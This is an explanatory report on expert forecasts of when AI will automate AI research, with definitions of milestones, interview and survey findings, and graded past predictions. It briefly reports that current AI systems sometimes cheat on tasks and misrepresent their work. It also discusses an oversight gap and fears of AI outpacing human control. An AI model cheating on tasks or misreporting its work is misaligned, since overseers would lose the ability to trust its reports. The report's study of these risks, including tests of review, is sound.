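# Expert forecasts of automated AI research and how to plan research around them

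## What automating AI research means

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work people do to build better AI systems: finding ideas, designing experiments, writing code, training models and analysing the results. People in the field call this work AI R&D. Companies already use AI for parts of it, and several intend to go much further, which makes research harder to plan. Suppose a group starts a project in October 2026 on a two-year grant, which runs until October 2028. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. This is a company's goal rather than a forecast, but some experts do expect AI to do such work faster than people before the grant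 ends, while others think this is decades away. The group might do better to leave part of its project until later if the first view is right, but would waste its grant by waiting if the second is.

The idea is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the early computer scientist I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

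Designing machines involves many different tasks, and AI is taking them over at different speeds. Good, however, treated machine design as a single activity that a machine either can or cannot do.

### The tasks inside AI research

An AI research project might start with a small question, such as whether a language model learns faster if the easy texts come first. Researchers have to choose that question over many others, which is a bet on what will matter. They then design an experiment with two models that differ only in the order of their texts, define "easy", and decide how large the models must be for the result to mean anything. Next they write the code and train the models. Training needs specialised chips, which are expensive and which colleagues also want, and long runs need watching because they fail in odd ways. The researchers then have to work out whether any difference between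 the two models is real, or due to luck or a bug in the code that sorted the texts. The answer usually suggests another question, and the process starts again.

Toner and colleagues divide this work between the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments from crashing, look for efficiency gains and assemble data. The two jobs overlap, and neither includes fundraising, hiring or buying hardware, which a laboratory also needs.

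Definitions also differ over which research counts. Toner and colleagues count only capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more capable). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes safety and security research. A planner needs the broader definition, because much of the field does alignment research (research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend), and an AI system that can run one kind of experiment can often run the other.

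The work can also be divided by seniority, and this division applies to all the tasks above. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in *When AI builds itself*, an account of its own use of AI. A new employee gets a specified task, such as repairing an export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and chooses the method. The most senior people decide which problems the team should work on.

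Execution means implementing, running and analysing research that someone has already specified. Research taste is skill at judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Anthropic also includes knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic says that Claude already matches or beats skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain whenever it has to choose the goal.

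A smaller team found a similar split. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an open model for mathematics and search, rates each of the team's own tasks on a five-level scale of AI autonomy. It puts experimentation and monitoring at level four, where AI works independently towards objectives that humans have set. It puts the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithm at level two, where AI follows procedures that humans specify. The ratings are the team's consensus opinion of its own work, so the exact levels deserve little weight. The difference between tasks is more informative, and a single figure for how automated the team is would have hidden it.

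Taste may not be beyond AI systems, though. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance), in some cases more accurately than human experts. But picking the better of two ideas that someone else has written down is much easier than finding a question.

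### Assistant, collaborator, researcher

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits in August and September 2025. Seventeen described roughly the same path, which the interviewers divide into three stages.

At first, AI is an assistant that makes researchers faster, while they still decide each step and check its work. The usual measure of this is uplift, the factor by which AI help multiplies the output or speed of human researchers. Someone who finishes a five-day task in one day has an uplift of five on that task, but quite possibly a much smaller uplift on the whole project.

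Next, AI becomes a collaborator that takes over sub-tasks while people still set the overall direction. Systems that work this way are called agents. They use tools to carry out multi-step tasks without a human directing each step. A researcher might ask an agent to reproduce a published result over the weekend, then read its write-up on Monday.

In the last stage, AI carries out the full research cycle, from question to result, without human involvement. A system that can do this is an automated AI researcher. One professor in the study expected companies at that point to try to remove humans "by all means", because humans would be slowing the work down.

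One interviewee gave similar estimates for the first two stages, at about five times his coding speed for the first and three to five times his speed for the second. The stages differ in who directs the work. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, uses much the same criterion, grading automation by how far AI organises, executes, validates and closes the research workflow, regardless of how often AI tools appear in it. A laboratory where everybody uses AI all day can therefore still be in the first stage. It can also be in two stages at once, as the ratings in *ZGCM-1* suggest.

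The experts expect these three stages, but no one has observed them yet. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. Some of the 25 were recruited because they had published on self-improving AI, so the agreement comes partly from people who already took the idea seriously.

Four interviewees tracked progress along this path by the length of task that AI can handle, from one or two hours of software work to research projects of forty hours or more. The standard version of this measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the current values. METR times skilled people on each task, has the AI agent try the same tasks, fits a curve of the agent's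 success rate against the human times, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several ways to misread the term. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person; on tasks it completes, the agent typically finishes several times faster. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons may differ greatly for other work. In a follow-up that METR (2026) describes, they were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Every task in the suite also has a clear specification and can be scored automatically, so somebody has already done the part of the work that calls for taste. A long horizon is therefore good evidence about execution but much weaker evidence that AI has reached the third stage.

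### Four events that are easy to confuse

Forecasts about "automating AI research" can refer to any of these:

1. AI writes most of the code. People still decide what the code should do and whether to accept it.
2. AI does all the coding. A system of this kind, an automated coder, could take over from an AI company's whole coding staff, including on the awkward jobs that agents now hand back.
3. AI does whole research projects without human help. This is the third stage above.
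4. AI progress itself accelerates, so that models improve more in a year than they used to.

The same label sometimes covers two of these events. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the acronym ASARA for systems that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company, which is roughly the third event. Field and colleagues used the acronym in their interviews for systems that "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, a looser definition chosen to avoid leading their interviewees. Agents that write most of a company's code arguably meet the loose definition already but fall far short of the strict one.

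The first event can happen without the fourth. Suppose a study takes ten weeks: three to write the code, four to run the experiments on a limited supply of chips, and three to choose the question, interpret the results and check them. If AI writes all the code ten times faster, the study still takes 7.3 weeks, and even if the code appeared instantly it would take seven. This is an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. The gain for the whole laboratory may be smaller still. If its chips were already busy around the clock, it will not finish more studies of this kind in a year, because each one will reach the queue sooner but wait there longer. Computing power is then the bottleneck, an input that limits progress however much the other inputs grow. Human checking can be a bottleneck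 too. The constraint inside Anthropic has already moved to people reviewing code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The record so far fits this picture. Claude's share of the code that Anthropic adds to its own codebase went from a few percent in early 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Yet the best score on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, with no visible acceleration. The comparison is rough because the index follows the best model from any company, and a gain inside one laboratory takes months to reach a released model. AI could also have helped a great deal without speeding up the rise, if progress would otherwise have slowed as the easy improvements ran out.

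The four events also may not happen in order. Anthropic had treated the absence of full automation as enough to consider the risk low for the time being. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) argues that AI progress could still speed up massively if AI took over all of the execution and people chose only the direction. The fourth event would then come before the third. Toner and colleagues describe the opposite possibility, a "fizzle", in which AI does more and more of the research but each improvement yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off.

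Good had in mind the third and fourth events reinforcing each other. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. "Intelligence explosion" now means a sharp acceleration through this process, in which years' worth of AI progress happens in months or less.

These events have different consequences for someone with a grant to spend. An automated coder makes a project cheaper without making it pointless. With an automated AI researcher, the project may no longer need its human researchers. Faster AI progress can undermine even a project done without the help of AI systems, because the models it studies may be obsolete before the results are published.

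### A group with three projects

Consider an imagined group of four researchers with a two-year grant. They have three candidate projects and cannot do justice to all of them.

Project 1 would make model training more efficient. It has a clear measure of success, the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed score, so whoever proposes a change can test it, check the result and try again. Anthropic gives each of its new models a small version of this job. The new model receives code that trains a small model and is asked to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks.

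Project 2 would define what counts as a good explanation of a model's behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a harmless request. One researcher attributes the refusal to examples in the training data, another attributes it to a component that becomes active inside the model, and a third explanation comes from prompting the model to explain itself. The group would need a standard for deciding which explanation is best. Perhaps a good explanation should predict what the model does in new cases, or perhaps it should show an engineer what to change. The group has no score to improve, because the project is meant to produce a defensible standard. Much of the work is arguing about cases, and the group may not agree at the end on whether it has succeeded.

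Project 3 would build tests of whether AI-produced research can be trusted. For instance, the group might plant known errors in experiments that agents have run and count how many the usual review catches. Chan and colleagues describe an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers could widen this gap by producing more experiments and code than people can review, and by making mistakes that are harder for people to notice. They could also narrow it, since agents leave detailed logs and AI can help with the checking. Laboratories need working tests to measure the gap before they start to rely on AI-produced research. Project 3 therefore has a deadline, unlike the other two projects, but the group does not know when it is.

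## What leading researchers expect, and by when

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research range from 2027 to "not with this technology". They differ partly because people disagree about how fast AI is improving, and partly because they are predicting different events. A group that wants to know how long it has for Project 3 needs to know which event each date refers to.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes updates to its forecasts, including *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) in August and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) in November. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a joint assessment by 22 researchers, appeared in September. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) repeats the dates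 given by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Lermen took them from a magazine article and Clark's newsletter.

| Who | When stated | Event | Date or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | 2022 onwards | Human-level AI | No date | Needs a different design from today's language models |
| Gary Marcus | 2022 onwards | Reliable general intelligence | No date | Needs symbolic reasoning as well as neural networks |
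| Toby Ord | 2025 | Continued fast gains from more computing power | Doubtful | Costs keep rising as they have |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | AI "research intern" | September 2026 | A goal the company said it might miss |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | "True automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | A goal the company said it might miss |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | About ten years | Agents must first gain several missing abilities |
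| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | Current AI builds the next generation autonomously | Perhaps in one to two years | The present feedback loop keeps strengthening |
| Jakub Pachocki | March 2026 | Fully automated research system made of many agents | 2028 | None reported |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI R&D with no human involved | 60% by the end of 2028 | None reported |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | None reported |
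| Chan, Winter and colleagues | September 2026 | AI does AI R&D projects that take people months | Mid-2028 | Recent trends continue |
| Lifland, Kokotajlo and others | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

### Dates from inside the companies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the company's two goals in October 2025 and added that it might fail completely. A company puts people and chips toward its goals, which makes reaching them more likely, but Altman gave no probability. Pachocki's date sounds more like a forecast, though he leads the work. OpenAI says it wants to build "a whole research lab in a data center". By the first of its two dates, it reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*,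 a summary of the September paper.

Clark's 60% is easier to plan with, because it leaves a 40% chance that the event happens later or never. He gave the figure in his newsletter, *Import AI*, arguing mainly from public evidence such as METR's time horizons and published coding benchmarks. But his forecast requires that no humans be involved, so it would fail if a company kept one person to approve each training run, however good the systems were.

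Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its successor, which would mean between January 2027 and January 2028. He bases this on a loop he believes has already started, in which AI writes much of Anthropic's code, this speeds up work on the next model, and that model can then do more of the work.

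Other executives began to talk this way in the autumn. A personal blog, therandomarchivist's *2027*, quotes the Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October 2026 that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", where RSI means recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases and would speed them up further over the next twelve months. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

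These autumn statements concern how fast a company improves its models while people still work there. None of them gives a date for an automated researcher. Companies also tend to list risks in a prospectus that may never occur, because investors can sue over omitted ones, and executives on an earnings call have a strong incentive to sound confident.

### The forecasters who returned to 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI starts 2027 doing research tasks under human direction and then learns to improve itself faster than people can follow. In December 2025 their group, the AI Futures Project, published the *AI Futures Model*, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. The group moved its forecast dates slightly earlier in August 2026, and in November it announced that the intelligence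 explosion would probably happen in 2027.

The group defines its milestones by what a company would choose. An automated coder exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

A company could therefore reach the coding milestone while its engineers still had plenty to do. Suppose AI writes 95% of its code and engineers write the 5% that the AI can't. Without AI, the engineers would have twenty times as much code to write by hand. The company might well prefer to lose the engineers than the AI, even though the hard 5% would then go unwritten. This milestone is easier to meet than one that requires a system able to take over every coding job.

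Until August, the group used METR's time horizons to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead call this method serviceable but very weak. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as developers train with more computing power and better methods, and the answer can change the forecast date a great deal.

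The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift. An uplift of one means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters subtract one, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extend the trend to the uplift they expect from an automated coder. For an engineer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5. After one doubling the engineer works twice as fast as without AI, after two doublings three times as fast, and after three doublings five times as fast. The group also added a method based on AI companies' revenue. The new methods hardly changed its dates but made the forecasters somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

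A METR report changed their minds in November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and on 5 November METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

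This relies heavily on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. If AI's share of the acceleration stays at 80%, METR's range implies an AI-driven speed-up of between about 1.2 and 2.4. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, although they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusion. Outsiders also cannot check the underlying evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts as proprietary. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

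Several other people revised their forecasts because of the same report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also thinks the report should not have changed people's views so much, since the companies had been saying for months that they were speeding up.

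The most alarming statements from November are about what could follow automated research. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Automated research might help cause such a catastrophe, but his six months is not a forecast of when research will be automated. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but also called for far more and better evidence. Mother Jones describes such short timelines as outliers even among people who worry about these risks, most of whom think in terms of a few years.

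### What the sceptics doubt

Some of the disagreement is about how to interpret agreed facts. Toner and colleagues describe how some observers see researchers using AI tools and think of Good's feedback loop, while others think of office workers moving from paper to spreadsheets, which made accounting much faster but still needed accountants.

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) was about a decade away. He thought agents still lacked abilities that any employee has, above all the ability to keep learning on the job. He had also found coding models of little use on an unusual program he had just written, and he took this as a reason to doubt that AI would soon automate AI research, where much of the code is new. That second argument is weaker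 now, because seven months later Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. This doesn't affect his point about learning on the job.

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that a machine needs a learned model of how the world works to predict the effects of its actions and plan. He does not think larger language models will acquire one. If he is right, the trend in time horizons will never reach automated AI research, so extending it cannot predict when that will arrive.

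Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data and need to be combined with symbolic reasoning. Models have improved a lot since then, but unreliability is still a problem for automated research, because one unnoticed error in the first week can spoil a three-month project. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who expect automation soon, acknowledge that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

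Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is mainly concerned with cost. He argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, needs huge increases in computing power for modest gains, and that companies could not keep paying for such increases for long. He questions the assumption that recent trends will continue, and discusses the feedback loop separately in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

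In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does much worse on real work there than the forecasts assume. In OpenAI's own research, the length of task that its systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend predicts. He thinks benchmarks mislead because their designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and these are neater than most real work.

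Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The report that changed the AI Futures Project's view was about Anthropic alone. So the most worried forecasters and their best-documented critic are partly looking at different companies, and both could be right about the ones they studied.

### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* has 22 authors, including Pachocki and Clark, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and academics such as Hinton and Bengio. A text that all of them accept is probably more cautious than what some of them believe. Even so, they write that AI is on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years, and possibly all of it.

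Researchers give several reasons why AI research may be automated before most other kinds of work. It happens mainly on computers, and many of its results can be clearly scored. Automating it would give a company a large advantage over its competitors. AI companies also have better data on their own work, and more expertise in it, than anyone else.

The paper gives a date of mid-2028 for AI doing projects that take people months, based on "some tentative extrapolations of recent trends." It gives no year for full automation, but asks readers to take seriously that this could happen within the next few years.

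Such dates can come from extrapolating time horizons, as in a calculation by a company researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025. The researcher assumed that horizons double every four months and guessed that a horizon of 40 hours, one working week, was five doublings away. That is 20 months, which gives the spring of 2027. Three more doublings would bring the horizon to 320 hours, about two months of full-time work, by the spring of 2028.

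The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If horizons doubled every seven months, the same eight doublings would take until the spring of 2030. At a 50% success rate, half of the two-month projects would still fail, and someone would have to identify which ones. The trend also covers only well-specified tasks, and Project 2 is not well specified.

The authors are less sure whether automated research would set off an intelligence explosion. They discuss several things that could prevent one:

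- New ideas may become harder to find. The evidence suggests that this would not stop an explosion, but it relies on limited data and simplified models.
- Experiments may need more computing power than companies have. The evidence is mixed.
- Training data may run short, more so in some fields than in others.
- Some tasks may resist automation. The authors have only indirect evidence, and no data on which tasks these will be.
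- Some steps take a long time however clever the researchers are. A training run can last three months or more, and the authors have no direct evidence on how much this would matter.

If none of these obstacles held, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation, according to one of their calculations. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that the researchers consider this outcome far from certain. Their doubts do not apply equally to the mid-2028 date, because AI could do months-long projects on schedule without causing an explosion. The group with three projects would have to plan for that possibility too.

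### What 25 researchers said in interviews

Individual forecasts rarely show why well-informed people disagree, so Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people to find out. They recruited seven by searching the literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through workshops at two large machine-learning conferences, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. They also asked for names of people who might disagree. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics, including five doctoral students. The rest worked at other technology companies or non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

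Seventeen interviewees expected AI to master coding first and then move to research. One company researcher thought a model that was really good at coding would already be close to very good at machine-learning research. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was judging ideas, since a model can easily produce any number of them.

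The interviews are good evidence about the order in which people expect things to happen but poor evidence about when, because none of the 14 core questions asked for a date. Company researchers mostly thought that steady improvements would lead to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need conceptual breakthroughs.

Some interviewees did not fit this pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, describing it as a huge search through the choices that affect a model. A doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the field, but expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within one or two years, or by autumn 2027. More efficient training is the subject of Project 1.

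Interviewees explained the split in several ways. People at the companies regularly discuss recursive self-improvement, with their leaders' encouragement, and have watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that raising such scenarios could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who believe in fast progress are also more likely to leave a university for a company. Sceptics pointed out that companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate. Insiders know more about unreleased systems, but their views may also reflect this self-selection and these incentives.

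Twenty of the people whom Field and colleagues interviewed ranked automated AI research among the gravest and most pressing dangers that AI poses. The interviewers asked how worried they were about this risk compared with other AI risks, but did so late in a conversation entirely about automated AI research, which may have raised the number. The most common concern, raised in 18 interviews, was that automated research would make every other AI risk worse. In 17, researchers feared that AI would develop faster than society could understand or control it. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. The figure of 20 is not a forecast, because a person can consider automated AI research extremely dangerous and still think it is decades away.

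The counts are less precise than they look. Severin Field developed the themes alone, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed with him. Anthropic's Claude sorted the transcripts, one at a time, into the categories in the paper's charts, including how clear the path is and how worried people are. Some numbers are also hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 interviewees expected companies to reserve advanced research systems increasingly for internal use, but in the results, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal. By either figure, a sizeable group thinks outsiders may learn of an automated researcher only after a company has been using it for a while.

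### What the surveys asked

In a 2025 pilot study with METR, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely the pace of AI progress was to triple by 2029. AI experts put the chance at 20%. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests on many subjects, put it at 8%.

Both groups answered before METR estimated that Anthropic was already progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a range that extends up to three times as fast. A forecaster who said 8% in 2025 therefore has good reason to reconsider that forecast. However, the estimate covers only one company, whose progress could slow again, and the question was about AI progress in general.

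AI Impacts, a group that surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, released its latest results in September 2026. Respondents answered the survey in December 2024, when Claude wrote very little of Anthropic's code. The results therefore show what the field thought before coding agents took over much of the programming at AI companies.

The wording of such surveys can matter more than their date. Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers for the group's previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). When they asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart even though occupations are made up of tasks, so the two questions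 are about nearly the same outcome.

### The forecasts grouped by event

AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic. The closest milestone to an AI that does all the coding is the AI Futures Project's automated coder, which has a looser standard. Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Since coding is part of research, this implies that he expected the automated coder at least as early.

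Most of the dates given for AI research without human researchers are surprisingly close, within about two years of each other. Amodei's range is January 2027 to January 2028. The AI Futures Project expects 2027, and Mowshowitz thinks 2027 is slightly less likely than not. OpenAI is aiming for March 2028. Clark gives a 60% chance by the end of 2028, and Kokotajlo earlier gave 50% by the same date.

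Some of the remaining gap comes from different definitions. If a company had automated researchers that outperformed any human team but kept ten people to approve experiments, the AI Futures Project's event would have happened but Clark's would not. The mid-2028 date in the September paper is for a weaker milestone than either, because a company whose AI can finish a three-month project may still need people to choose which project to do.

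The forecasts also agree partly because of who gives dates. People who expect automated research soon put a year on it, while the best-known sceptics tend to talk about AGI or human-level AI. Karpathy's forecast of AGI in a decade, taken literally, puts automated research no later than about 2035, and it could come earlier, since AGI would have to do AI research along with everything else. LeCun and Marcus disagree with the company researchers about more than timing, because they doubt that systems of the current kind can reach human-level AI at all.

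Forecasters disagree most about whether AI progress will accelerate. Superforecasters gave an 8% chance that its pace would triple by 2029, while the AI Futures Project now expects an intelligence explosion, a much larger change, in 2027. The September paper argues only that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one.

For the group whose grant ends in October 2028, nearly all the dated forecasts of an automated researcher fall during the grant or less than three months after it ends. Clark's 60% forecast leaves a 40% chance that people will still be doing at least some of the work in 2029.

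## How much weight the forecasts can bear

If the group took these dates at face value, it would plan for automated researchers to arrive before its grant runs out. It can first check four things about each forecast:

1. What exactly does the forecaster predict? "Automated research" could still leave people choosing every project.
2. Who decides whether the forecast came true, and can anyone else see the evidence?
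3. What does the forecaster gain from being believed?
4. How did earlier forecasts from the same source turn out?

OpenAI's goal of an AI "research intern" by September 2026 does badly on the second check because OpenAI chose the phrase and the date, and also reported on its own progress when the date came. Clark forecasts a clearer event, AI R&D with no human involved, but only someone inside a company could confirm it.

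Even a forecast in plain words can be hard to score. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could be writing all code within a year, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. The prediction was wrong if "all" is taken literally, and Anthropic is only one company. Still, Amodei came closer than Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that makes training data for automating software engineering. Erdil said in the same article that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software tasks on its own. His larger claim, that automating all of AI R&D would be vastly harder, is still unresolved.

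### Predictions for 2025

Nobody can check forecasts about automated AI researchers yet, so evidence of forecasters' accuracy has to come from related questions with earlier deadlines. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict how far AI would get by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened.

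| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
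| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were unusually bullish, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, they underestimated progress in cybersecurity and greatly underestimated revenue growth. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and the growth of public concern.

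RE-Bench, which METR built to track the automation of AI R&D, is the measure closest to automated research. During 2025 the best AI system overtook the human experts on it, in a result that covers five of the benchmark's seven problems, but the year ended without an automated researcher. The problems are self-contained and give quick feedback, whereas a real laboratory has millions of lines of code and many experiments running at once. A forecaster can therefore predict the score almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about when AI will do research.

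In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that two forecasters can expect similar benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Erdil, for example, expects AGI to take decades because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

Some forecasts about research tasks have predicted slower progress than actually occurred. Transformer reports that respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought AI might be able to download and fine-tune an open language model (train it further for a particular purpose) by 2028. RE-Bench includes a fine-tuning problem, so this date was probably at least two years late. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews predictions from mid-January of that year and finds that the one about time horizons was already too conservative by early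 March. Both cases are evidence that forecasters underestimate progress in executing well-specified work, but they don't test forecasts about research taste.

Few sources publish a long record of how their predictions turned out. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, lists 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. By the team's own grading, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Readers can't tell from these results whether the team was overconfident, because that would require a probability for each prediction. But most of the predictions were for the following twelve months, and fewer than half of the 69 came true in full, so a planner should be wary of treating any single statement about 2028 as a schedule.

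### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) contains many numerical predictions, which makes it easier to grade than most forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 100% means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 50% means that it is moving half as fast.

In February 2026, overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. If everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes all of 2027 in the scenario, would instead last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

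The graders got 65% by averaging within categories first, so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. Taken individually, the predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who wrote the grading, had raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90%. Some of the August rise may be due to a change in method, because the group had by then dropped its oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores.

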